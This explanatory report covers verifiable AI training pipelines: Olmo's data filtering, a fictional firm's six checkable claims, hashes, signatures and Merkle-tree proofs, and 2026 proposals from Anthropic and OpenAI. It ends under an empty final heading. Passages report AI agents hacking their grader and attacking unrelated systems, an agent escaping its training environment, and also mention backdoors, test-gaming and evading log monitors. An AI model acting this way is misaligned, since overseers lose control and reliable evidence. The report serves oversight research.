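# Verifiable AI pipelines: what companies propose and what verification would require

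## What is an AI pipeline, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw data into an AI model. A company collects and filters the data, trains the model on it in several stages, tests the result and serves it to users. The pipeline is verifiable to the extent that someone other than the people who ran it can check what they did. A checker might want to know which texts the model was trained on, which code ran, how much computing power the company used, or whether the model users have today is the one that passed the safety tests.

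Outsiders can check almost none of this for most commercial models, and having the finished model doesn't help much. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a file of billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how they were produced. Any surviving record of that is in other files created during the work.

### From web pages to a working model

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything it has on its Olmo models, which makes them the easiest to follow from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult content, non-English pages and pages that were too short or too long, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact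 copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. The team then trained many tiny models on different blends of the data to find which topics to favour. They used the best pages up to seven times, added scientific papers and computer code, and ended with about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The records from this stage are the raw snapshots, the filtering code with its blocklists, the final data files and a list of the order in which training read them. Even at this level of openness, the data files the Olmo team released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, though the team states that they cover every token.

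In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats for trillions of tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, trained for about nine and a half days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. The team then ran a shorter round on selected mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. They ran this round twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights, so no single run produced the model. Pretraining ended with a round on long documents. It leaves behind code, settings, random seeds, a log of the model's error as it falls, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

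Later training turns this text-predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team first had the model imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a grading program rewards the good attempts. The files to keep are the examples, pairs, problems and grading code, as well as those from discarded runs. The team tried four learning rates for the imitation stage alone. Training can also continue after a release. After publishing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

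Testing produces a set of questions, the code that asks and scores them, and the transcripts. The Olmo team also wrote a tool to remove test questions from the training data, since a high score means little if the model has already trained on the answers. At release, a developer either publishes the weights or, as most of the leading companies do, loads them on its own servers and sells access. Serving the model adds parts that weren't involved in training, such as a standing instruction to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and software that routes requests between models. Serving also produces configuration files and request logs, which companies mostly keep private.

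*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a usable training record would contain: the datasets with their versions and sampling rules, the scripts, the software libraries, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, the start and end times, and fingerprints of the logs and final weights. With enough of this information, an outsider can resume a training run partway through. For example, *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models trained on the Olmo corpus, came with 386 saved training states and the code to regenerate the data behind any step, so anyone with the processors can resume training from any of those states.

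### Six claims about one model

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, releases a model called Heron, which has 30 billion weights. Calder says that it pretrained Heron on 6 trillion tokens, using 1,000 processors for 50 days, and saved a checkpoint every twelve hours. That makes 100 checkpoints, one for every 60 billion tokens. After pretraining, Calder trained Heron for another two weeks. It then tested Heron on 1,000 dangerous requests and reports that the model refused 990 of them. Calder now sells access to Heron over the internet.

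Calder is making six separate claims, and any one of them can be false while the other five hold.

| Claim | What Calder asserts | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Heron learned from the stated 6 trillion tokens and nothing else | A batch of files labelled as forum posts holds pirated novels |
| Training | The published code and settings, on 1,000 processors for 50 days, produced these weights | The grading program also rewarded short answers, and the published code leaves that line out |
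| Test | Heron refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Calder ran the test on an earlier checkpoint; the final Heron would have refused 970, still an acceptable number |
| Serving | Customers get the Heron that Calder tested | At busy hours a smaller, cheaper model answers one request in ten |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant happened outside the record | In another building Calder trained a second Heron that refuses nothing, for its own staff |
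| Safety | Heron behaves acceptably | Calder recorded everything honestly, and Heron still helps a poisoner who words the request cleverly |

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider saves money by swapping in a cheaper model, and that the swap is hard to detect for an outsider who can only send questions and read replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a partial remedy by scoring a batch of replies on how unlikely the advertised model would have been to write them. In 13 of 16 trial settings, this caught a one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time, with false alarms on honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. Detection is difficult partly because honest providers run the same model in different ways.

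The serving claim has to cover the whole configuration, not just the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model's real-world behaviour can change materially when someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. The programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, held in San Francisco in May 2026, still listed as an open question how to ensure that deployed systems match the ones that evaluators examined.

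Calder cannot prove completeness by producing a file, because it has to show that something does not exist. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "portfolio blindness" for the corresponding mistake in an audit, where the auditor finds the flagship product well controlled but never sees the internal research model or the custom version for one customer. The words "and nothing else" give the data claim a milder form of the same problem.

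Even a perfect record of how Calder made Heron would not show whether Heron is safe. Tan and colleagues concede that a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears in the input, can survive every check on the integrity of the files. Heron could also be harmless even if its record were false.

### Disclosure, testing, audit and verification

People use "disclosure", "testing", "audit" and "verification" almost interchangeably, and they shouldn't. If Calder states that it removed virology papers from Heron's training data, that is disclosure. If a university laboratory asks Heron virology questions and scores the replies, that is testing. If an outside firm reads Calder's filtering policy, interviews the engineers and judges the practice against a written standard, that is an audit. Verification means checking Calder's statement without relying on its word. For instance,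 Calder could commit to the filtered files in advance, so that nobody can swap them later, and a checker could then rerun part of the training to see whether training on those files produces the next checkpoint from the previous one.

Disclosure is the easiest of the four, but companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its documents on Gemini 2.5.

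Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 model releases for 24 items about pretraining and found 8.9 per release on average. No release adequately documented the overlap between its training data and its tests. In 24 comparisons of a release with its predecessor, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. The scores measure whether a statement exists, so a developer could get full marks with false statements.

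Very complete disclosure begins to serve as verification, because anyone with all the files and enough processors can redo the work. Olmo takes this approach. A company that makes its money by selling access to its model is unlikely to do the same, because releasing the files would give away what it sells.

Testing has a different gap. It measures the copy of the model being tested but shows little about how that copy was made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that turns out to be easy to misuse. Either someone trained its safeguards away or the safeguards never worked, and questioning the public product may not settle which. A dishonest company might also recognise the test questions and arrange special answers.

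Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, which the paper judged infeasible as of January 2026, they could rule out significant deliberate deception. The paper treats verification as one part of an audit and uses the term more loosely, for any confirmation that a specific claim is true. The stricter sense matters for pipelines because a company willing to falsify Heron's training log can give the false log to its auditor.

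### The cryptographic vocabulary

Calder wants to let people check its files without disclosing them. Most proposals for doing this rely on a few techniques from cryptography and chip design.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file with a public formula. Changing one comma in Heron's 6 trillion tokens changes the hash. If the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

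A digital signature uses two matching keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. If Calder signs the hash of Heron's weights, anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key vouched for exactly that file. The signature does not prove that what the holder says about the file is true.

A commitment is a value computed from hidden data. After publishing the value, Calder cannot pass off different data as the original. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes commitments as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of it.

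In an attestation, a processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. A checker who trusts the manufacturer can then rely a good deal less on the machine's owner. (Software engineers also use the word for signed statements about how someone built a file, and Tan and colleagues use it that way.)

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Calder could use one to prove that the weights it committed to produced a particular answer while keeping the weights private. The programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* also included the open question of how to scale such proofs to modern models.

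### Three kinds of checker

How much any of this evidence is worth depends on whom the checker suspects.

Calder's own security team worries that an intruder or disloyal employee might slip files into the training data or swap the weights, perhaps to give Heron a hidden loyalty. The team trusts its management, and it can go anywhere in the building and open every file. Tan and colleagues write for roughly this sort of checker, an organisation guarding its own systems. Their design assumes that the place where checks run can enforce the rules and keep proper logs.

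Customers and regulators worry that Calder itself is making false statements, though it has a reputation to lose and can be taken to court. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough in this case. Confidential computing is a set of chip features that shield a running program even from the machine's owner. With it, a customer could find out exactly which model is replying, and a developer could show a regulator that its training data contains no dangerous knowledge.

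Rival companies and foreign governments worry that others will cheat on an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) says that trusted ways of checking claims could help avoid an AI arms race. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even when a state is determined to hide a violation. Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would work against such a state, because its designers built it for commercial use and did not plan for attacks by great powers.

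Calder's servers sign each day's training log with a secret key. For its security team, a valid signature is good evidence that nobody without the key has altered the log since. But if two governments agreed to limit training runs and Calder operated under one of them, the signature would show the other government little more than that Calder signed the log. Calder holds the key, and its own government could order it to sign a false log.

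Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in the rival's country. Calder also has the hardware to itself for months and can try to tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to avoid these problems by recording what passes over the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

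The foreign government also has less access than Calder's security team. The team can read the data files, but a rival government will never be allowed to, so it needs evidence that reveals no secrets. It also has to consider the possibility of an undeclared data centre, whereas the security team has a fair idea of where all of Calder's processors are. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will target the weakest check. Flawless logs from the declared site are therefore of little use if the search for undeclared sites is poor.

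Evidence that is good enough for a treaty can still miss what the security team needs to detect. Baker and colleagues focus on activity that occupies thousands of chips for months. Their scope includes a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. The data a saboteur needs to plant a backdoor could easily fit in the remaining 10%.

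## What have AI companies proposed, and what have they built?

In April 2020, academics and employees of OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the first broad statement of the aim. They argued that a company's published principles on safety and fairness were worth little if outsiders could not check whether the company followed them. They recommended audit trails, outside auditors, secure hardware for AI work and precise records of the computing power each project used. The first author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI at the time and later led *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper with the four levels of assurance.

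By December 2026, AI companies had proposed much more than they had built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a working prototype that addressed the serving claim, but its purpose was to protect the company from intruders. Several companies also run private inference services, which use protected hardware to hide users' requests from the operator. Rival companies and governments also need evidence about training and completeness, but on those subjects AI companies had mostly written essays and policy papers.

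### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals with deadlines, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first goals date from February 2026 and cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and policy. The company hopes that public deadlines will force its departments to coordinate and that other developers will publish similar lists.

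These are internal goals, so Anthropic chooses them, decides whether it has met them and can rewrite them. It also redacts the public version, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid describing its defences to attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, get the full text. Outsiders can't tell whether the most demanding commitments are in the part they can read, but they can follow the revisions because Anthropic logs changes and archives old versions.

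The February version, preserved on Anthropic's *Previous goals* page, listed seven candidates for "moonshot" security projects. One was a study of whether Anthropic could adopt confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. If Calder used confidential computing this way for Heron, it could collect attestations from the first experiment to the last round of training, and would then have hardware evidence for its training claim. Another was a pilot in which staff would reach models only through a controlled interface and never handle the raw weights, so that the company would have a single access point to monitor. The list also included software that flags unusual activity and continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs.

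Anthropic promised to start one to three projects by 1 April, and on 2 April it announced two. The first was a mock secure research environment, a very small trial of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and similarly strict physical protection. Anthropic wanted to know how much these measures would slow its staff down. It did not choose the confidential computing study or the interface pilot.

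The second was "provable inference", which was not on the public list in February. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Anthropic wanted to sign each output to tie it to a specific set of weights, because it feared that a very capable attacker might break into its systems and modify a model after training. If an intruder swapped Heron's weights, customers might not notice, but Calder's security team would see that the answers no longer came from the approved weights.

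Another of the roadmap's goals covers much more of the pipeline. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work, and to have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI models. The company calls this an "eyes on everything" state. One stated purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models.

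If Anthropic manages this, it will have much of the raw material for a training claim and some of the material for a completeness claim. But Anthropic decides which work counts as critical, and a second Heron in another building would show up only if somebody had decided to record what happens there. AI would also be reading the records of work that AI increasingly does, so Calder's team would want to know whether a model that had learned to hide something could also influence the model searching the logs.

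### What Anthropic finished, delayed and dropped

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had fully met the goal for provable inference. It had built a prototype that runs on the systems serving real users and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all the tokens (fragments of text) that pass between its machines, and had already found one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch" this way.

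This is a real result, and there are few like it, but it is limited. Signing the traffic shows that nobody altered the tokens between one machine and the next. It does not link the tokens to the weights, which is what the prototype is meant to do. Signing did reveal the glitch, but the glitch was an accident, and the same system might still miss an attacker who knows how it works.

Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification". It explained that it wants high assurance in the integrity of the token stream, which can be achieved in several ways, and that "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it thinks necessary. The new name is probably more accurate, but it also implies a lower standard, because a company can verify work by rerunning a sample of it, with some chance of error that a proof would not normally allow. The difference may be small for Anthropic's security team,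 but a customer who suspects Anthropic itself would care more about the error rate and about who chooses the sample.

In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of its secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September so that it could move people to more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It added that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original goal. It plans to put some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

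Anthropic also retired a goal on training in line with Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, and stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its later training data because the review had found nothing that existing checks missed. It finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then decided against setting a public goal on the subject. It completed one goal early, building an automated system to attack Anthropic's safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attacker on all 24 combinations of a test question and a safeguard.

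Anthropic designed, ran and marked that comparison itself, as it did for every other entry in the log. That is no reason to think the entries are false, and the log includes awkward admissions that a company writing pure publicity would have left out. But the log is disclosure in the sense used earlier, and an outside reader can't tell a finished prototype from a half-finished one.

Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements meant to protect weights and training from tampering, has a later target date of 1 July 2027, and the company aims to make only "a strong majority" of the improvements by that date.

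### Checks between companies

Anthropic staff have also written about what rival companies would need to check one another. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how much of its AI development Anthropic already hands to AI. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. If AI keeps taking over more of this work, a system might eventually design and train its own successor without human help, known as recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing before that happens.

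Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

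This is the completeness claim on a world scale. Calder would have to show its rivals that none of its processors, in any building, was still training a successor to Heron. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this would be hard. They write that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the equipment has many innocent uses, and that a company that secretly continued could inherit the lead. They think even detecting a violation, which is a lower standard than verification, is much harder than with other technologies. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites, as a sign that verification is possible in principle. But such arrangements took decades to build, and they don't think AI developers have that long.

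Anthropic has said what it expects it would do once a verification system exists. None exists yet, so the offer requires nothing of the company today, and a company that wanted to look responsible without ever pausing could make the same one. But Favaro and Clark have a fair reason for the condition. They say a single lab could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who is ahead. They also commit the Anthropic Institute, which published the article, to research on the missing systems, and outsiders can look for that research.

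Anthropic's proposals to governments have moved in the same direction. In July 2026 it counted its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for policymakers, as meeting a goal on its roadmap. The February version of that goal described a "regulatory ladder", with transparency and basic oversight for today's models, stricter outside testing as capabilities grow, and eventually something closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance. The framework focuses on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems. By October Anthropic had concluded that this might not be enough, and that governments might need to target the speed of development directly. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 or explain why it hasn't.

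That shift makes the checking much harder. Releases are public, so to block a dangerous one, a regulator mainly needs sound test results and some assurance that the released model is the tested one. Development happens inside the company before any release, so to check its speed, a regulator would also need evidence for the training and completeness claims.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to get some of this evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought this was urgent because AI had been speeding up its own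 development since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Of these proposals, this one is the most direct about who would do the checking. It relies on people and access, and needs no new cryptography. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It scheduled its proposal on how to fund them, give them access and keep them independent for later, with a target date of 15 December.

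*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, confirmed that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had taken two steps on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. It had also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

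Even a simple rule like the wait takes a lot of evidence to verify. Suppose Calder adopts it and finishes Heron on 1 March. Until 15 March, nobody may use Heron to help design its successor. A checker would need a log of every use of Heron inside Calder and a reason to think the log is complete. The checker would also need a way to tell forbidden research from permitted research, since the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. Calder could also avoid the rule by deciding that Heron doesn't advance the frontier. Looking into any of this would require access inside Calder, which an embedded evaluator would have.

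### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has concentrated on what governments should require. In May 2026 it published a playbook for third-party evaluations, and in June it proposed a federal law that would require some outside assessment. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress build a national framework from existing and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework and the legal requirements. They would also have to report serious incidents, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers.

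OpenAI gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI would write standards and certify private assessors. Once it had the staff, it would also evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not stop a release. If it missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. That gives developers a reason to prefer a slow and poorly funded CAISI, although OpenAI also asks Congress to fund it properly and let it hire quickly.

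The choice of agency is in dispute. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had just put the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, in charge of evaluating the risks. Civilian scientists could probably publish their findings more easily than the NSA could. Neither agency would reassure a rival state. To provide that reassurance, OpenAI suggests that the network of national AI safety institutes might in time develop shared methods and measures to build confidence.

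Most of the blueprint concerns audits and tests, and none of its minimum requirements would oblige Calder to show which data or code produced Heron. OpenAI comes close to the serving claim in two places. It wants clear thresholds for when a changed model needs a new evaluation, and it wants federal agencies to rely on evaluations of the system "as deployed", including its filters and controls. It also asks for periodic outside assessments that cover models used inside the company and progress towards recursive self-improvement. An outside assessor might then find the second Heron that Calder keeps for its own staff.

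In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures across companies and countries. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, described in the headline as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". If the tool works as described, it would, like Anthropic's central records, let a company see what is running on its own machines.

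On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes a threshold. To measure capability, they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the idea a week earlier.

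Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The second gap is the serious one for verification because, whatever the score's merits, it would come from the company that the limit binds. Calder could submit an earlier checkpoint's score or hide a stronger model. A limit on capability therefore depends on evidence that the company measured the right model and isn't hiding a stronger one.

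| Proposal | Claim to be verified | Who checks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's inference verification | Serving: outputs come from a specific set of weights | Anthropic | Prototype running on production systems |
| Anthropic's study of confidential computing | Training, and possibly data | Anthropic | On the February list; not chosen in April |
| Anthropic's central development records | Training, and completeness within the company | Anthropic, with AI searching the records | Planned for 1 January 2027 |
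| Amodei's embedded evaluators | That a company keeps its safety commitments, including in training | Outside assessors | At work in Anthropic; a proposal for the rest of the industry |
| The 14-day wait that Lotz reported | Completeness: no early use of a new model in capability research | Anthropic; embedded evaluators could | Adopted as an experiment |
| The verified pause in Anthropic's June article | Completeness: nobody is still training | The companies, checking each other | No system exists; research promised |
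| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Test claims, and compliance with safety rules | Private auditors, certified assessors and CAISI | Proposal to Congress |
| Shared capability limits from OpenAI | Test, safety and completeness | Nobody named | Proposal with a suggested measure |

### Objections and replies

One complaint about these plans is that they specify the obligations more fully than the measurements or the people who would take them. This complaint fits OpenAI's blueprint, which lists seven minimum requirements for developers but concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI calls potentially the most important safety issue of the coming decade. CAISI would still have to invent the measurement methods and create a scheme for certifying assessors. The November post on capability limits similarly proposes a duty to prove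 that safeguards are adequate without defining what would count as proof.

OpenAI says it left the details open on purpose. It offers guiding principles, expects policymakers, companies and technical experts to settle the specifics together, and wants CAISI to take on new duties only as it gets the people and money for them. This is reasonable advice for building an agency, since a new body that takes on everything at once is likely to do it all badly, but it is less convincing as a plan for verification. If Congress passes the duties first and the measurements take five years to develop, companies will spend those years filing self-reports that look like compliance.

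A milder version of the complaint applies to Anthropic. It put evaluators in place before publishing its views on how to protect their independence, and it set a deadline for central records without a public test of what "comprehensive" means. Still, it has something running that people can criticise, and such criticism often improves measurements.

Other critics doubt the motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. By the time of the second essay, Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. An agreed slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He also reports that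 Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their support could mean that the plan is sensible or that it is comfortable for the companies involved.

OpenAI's blueprint invites the same suspicion. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company is more comfortable facing only a national regulator that cannot block a release than facing fifty states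 as well.

Amodei defends Anthropic's position as a leading AI company by arguing that it can start a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread because job candidates and customers come to expect them elsewhere. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example encourages others to join both races, and he calls its best practices "still woefully inadequate". On this view, a verified pipeline at Anthropic would be good, but the company's race to build superintelligence would still be bad.

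Both companies reply that caution has hurt them commercially. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In the passage that Lotz quotes, he calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also insists in its blueprint that elected governments, not any single company, should set the pace.

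These replies would be more credible if anyone could check them. The public knows about the six-week delay because Amodei announced it, and about the September pause because OpenAI did. Each company is claiming that certain computers did not do certain work for a certain time. A verified pause would require rivals to prove this kind of claim to one another. Neither company has published evidence that would let a suspicious competitor confirm its claim. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to vouch for its delay if their access includes the schedule of training runs.

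If inference verification catches a swapped model, it does so whether Anthropic built it out of conscience or to please investors. Motive matters more for what a company builds first. Anthropic has started with protection against intruders, which it would want even if no regulator or rival ever asked to inspect anything. It passed over the confidential computing study, which might have produced evidence that outsiders could use. A pause that depends on everyone else's agreement may never happen. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how difficult it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how.

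## How do signed records tie a model to its data and code?

Software companies faced a similar problem long before AI. They build programs from their own source code and libraries that outsiders wrote, and an attacker who slips malicious code into a build reaches every user. The industry guards against this by hashing every input and output of a build, signing a statement that links them, and entering the statement in a public log that allows additions but no changes. Several groups are now adapting this method to AI models.

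### Heron's records, step by step

Suppose Calder adopts the method for Heron. It starts with a data manifest, a list of the files in the training set with the hash of each. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same format for a finished model, where each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. Calder then hashes the manifest, so one 32-byte value identifies all 6 trillion tokens. It signs a statement that this manifest came from specific raw files and a specific version of the filtering code.

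During pretraining, Calder signs a statement for each of the 100 checkpoints. Each statement gives the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the training code, the settings, the data manifest and the new checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Heron takes up 60 gigabytes, so the checkpoints take up at least 6 terabytes. Their hashes total 3,200 bytes, so Calder can publish the hashes and keep the checkpoints private. Another statement links the last checkpoint, and the examples and grading code from later training, to the final weights. A final statement links those weights, the 1,000 dangerous requests and the scoring code to the test report.

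Each statement also contains the hash of the statement before it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from the chipmaker Intel, calls these linked statements a provenance chain. If Calder later edits the data statement, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the first checkpoint's statement. Calder would have to redo every later statement as well.

Calder could do exactly that, because it holds the signing key, and this is why the method needs a log. Once Calder has entered a statement in a log that other people keep copies of, it can't quietly replace the statement or pretend to have made it earlier. (It can still leave a statement out altogether, and the log won't reveal the gap.)

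An auditor follows the chain backwards. Suppose the auditor has the Heron file and the report of 990 refusals. The auditor hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the test report. If Calder ran the test on an earlier checkpoint and recorded that checkpoint's hash, the two won't match and the test claim fails. If they do match, the auditor checks the report's signature, finds the statement that records how the final weights were produced, and continues through the 100 checkpoints to the data manifest. A laptop can check all 103 signatures in under a second. The checking software in Atlas works similarly. It confirms who signed, compares the hashes with the expected values, checks that the recorded steps ran as they should have, and traces the chain as far back as the auditor wants.

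A customer who only buys access to Heron can't take even the first step, because the weights are on Calder's servers and the customer has no file to hash.

### Finding one document among a billion

The manifest's hash fixes the whole training set, but a checker would need the entire manifest to check a single document against that hash. For 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) documents, the document hashes alone fill 34 gigabytes. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a checker needs only a few of them.

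Calder hashes every document. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many, and repeats this step until one hash remains. For 2^30 documents, this takes 30 rounds. Calder publishes the last hash, called the root, as its commitment to the whole set.

When a regulator asks to see document 5, Calder hands over a text and the hashes needed to prove that it is the one in the committed set. These are the hash of document 6, the hash that covers documents 7 and 8, the one that covers 1 to 4, the one that covers 9 to 16, and so on, up to one that covers half the collection. The regulator hashes the text, combines the result with the first supplied hash, hashes that, and repeats with each remaining hash. After 30 combinations the regulator should arrive at the published root, whereas a different text would lead to a different root. Each of the 30 supplied hashes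 is 32 bytes, so the proof is 960 bytes.

Doubling the collection adds only one hash to the proof. For the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo team had left after removing duplicates, a proof would take 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

Calder will often want to prove that something, such as a pirated novel, is not in the training data. The tree above doesn't help with this, because the novel could be at any of a billion positions and a proof about one position reveals nothing about the others.

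The remedy is to place each document by its hash. If Calder sorts the documents by hash before building the tree, the novel can only go between two particular neighbours. Calder can then show that it's absent by proving that those neighbours are consecutive, which takes two ordinary proofs, or 1,920 bytes, plus the neighbours' hashes. Someone still has to check that the whole list is in order, or Calder could hide the novel out of sequence. A variant called a sparse Merkle tree reserves a slot for every possible hash, leaving nearly all of them empty. Calder shows that the novel's one slot is empty. By the rules of the structure, a document in any other slot doesn't belong to the set, so nobody has to check the order. The proof stays short because the checker can work out the values of wholly empty branches without Calder's help.

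Even a perfect proof of absence covers only one exact file, because a pirated copy with a different page header has a different hash. Aguirre and Millet (2024) mention a related limit in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*: a checker needs the claimed training data to compare it with a hash.

### What companies use today

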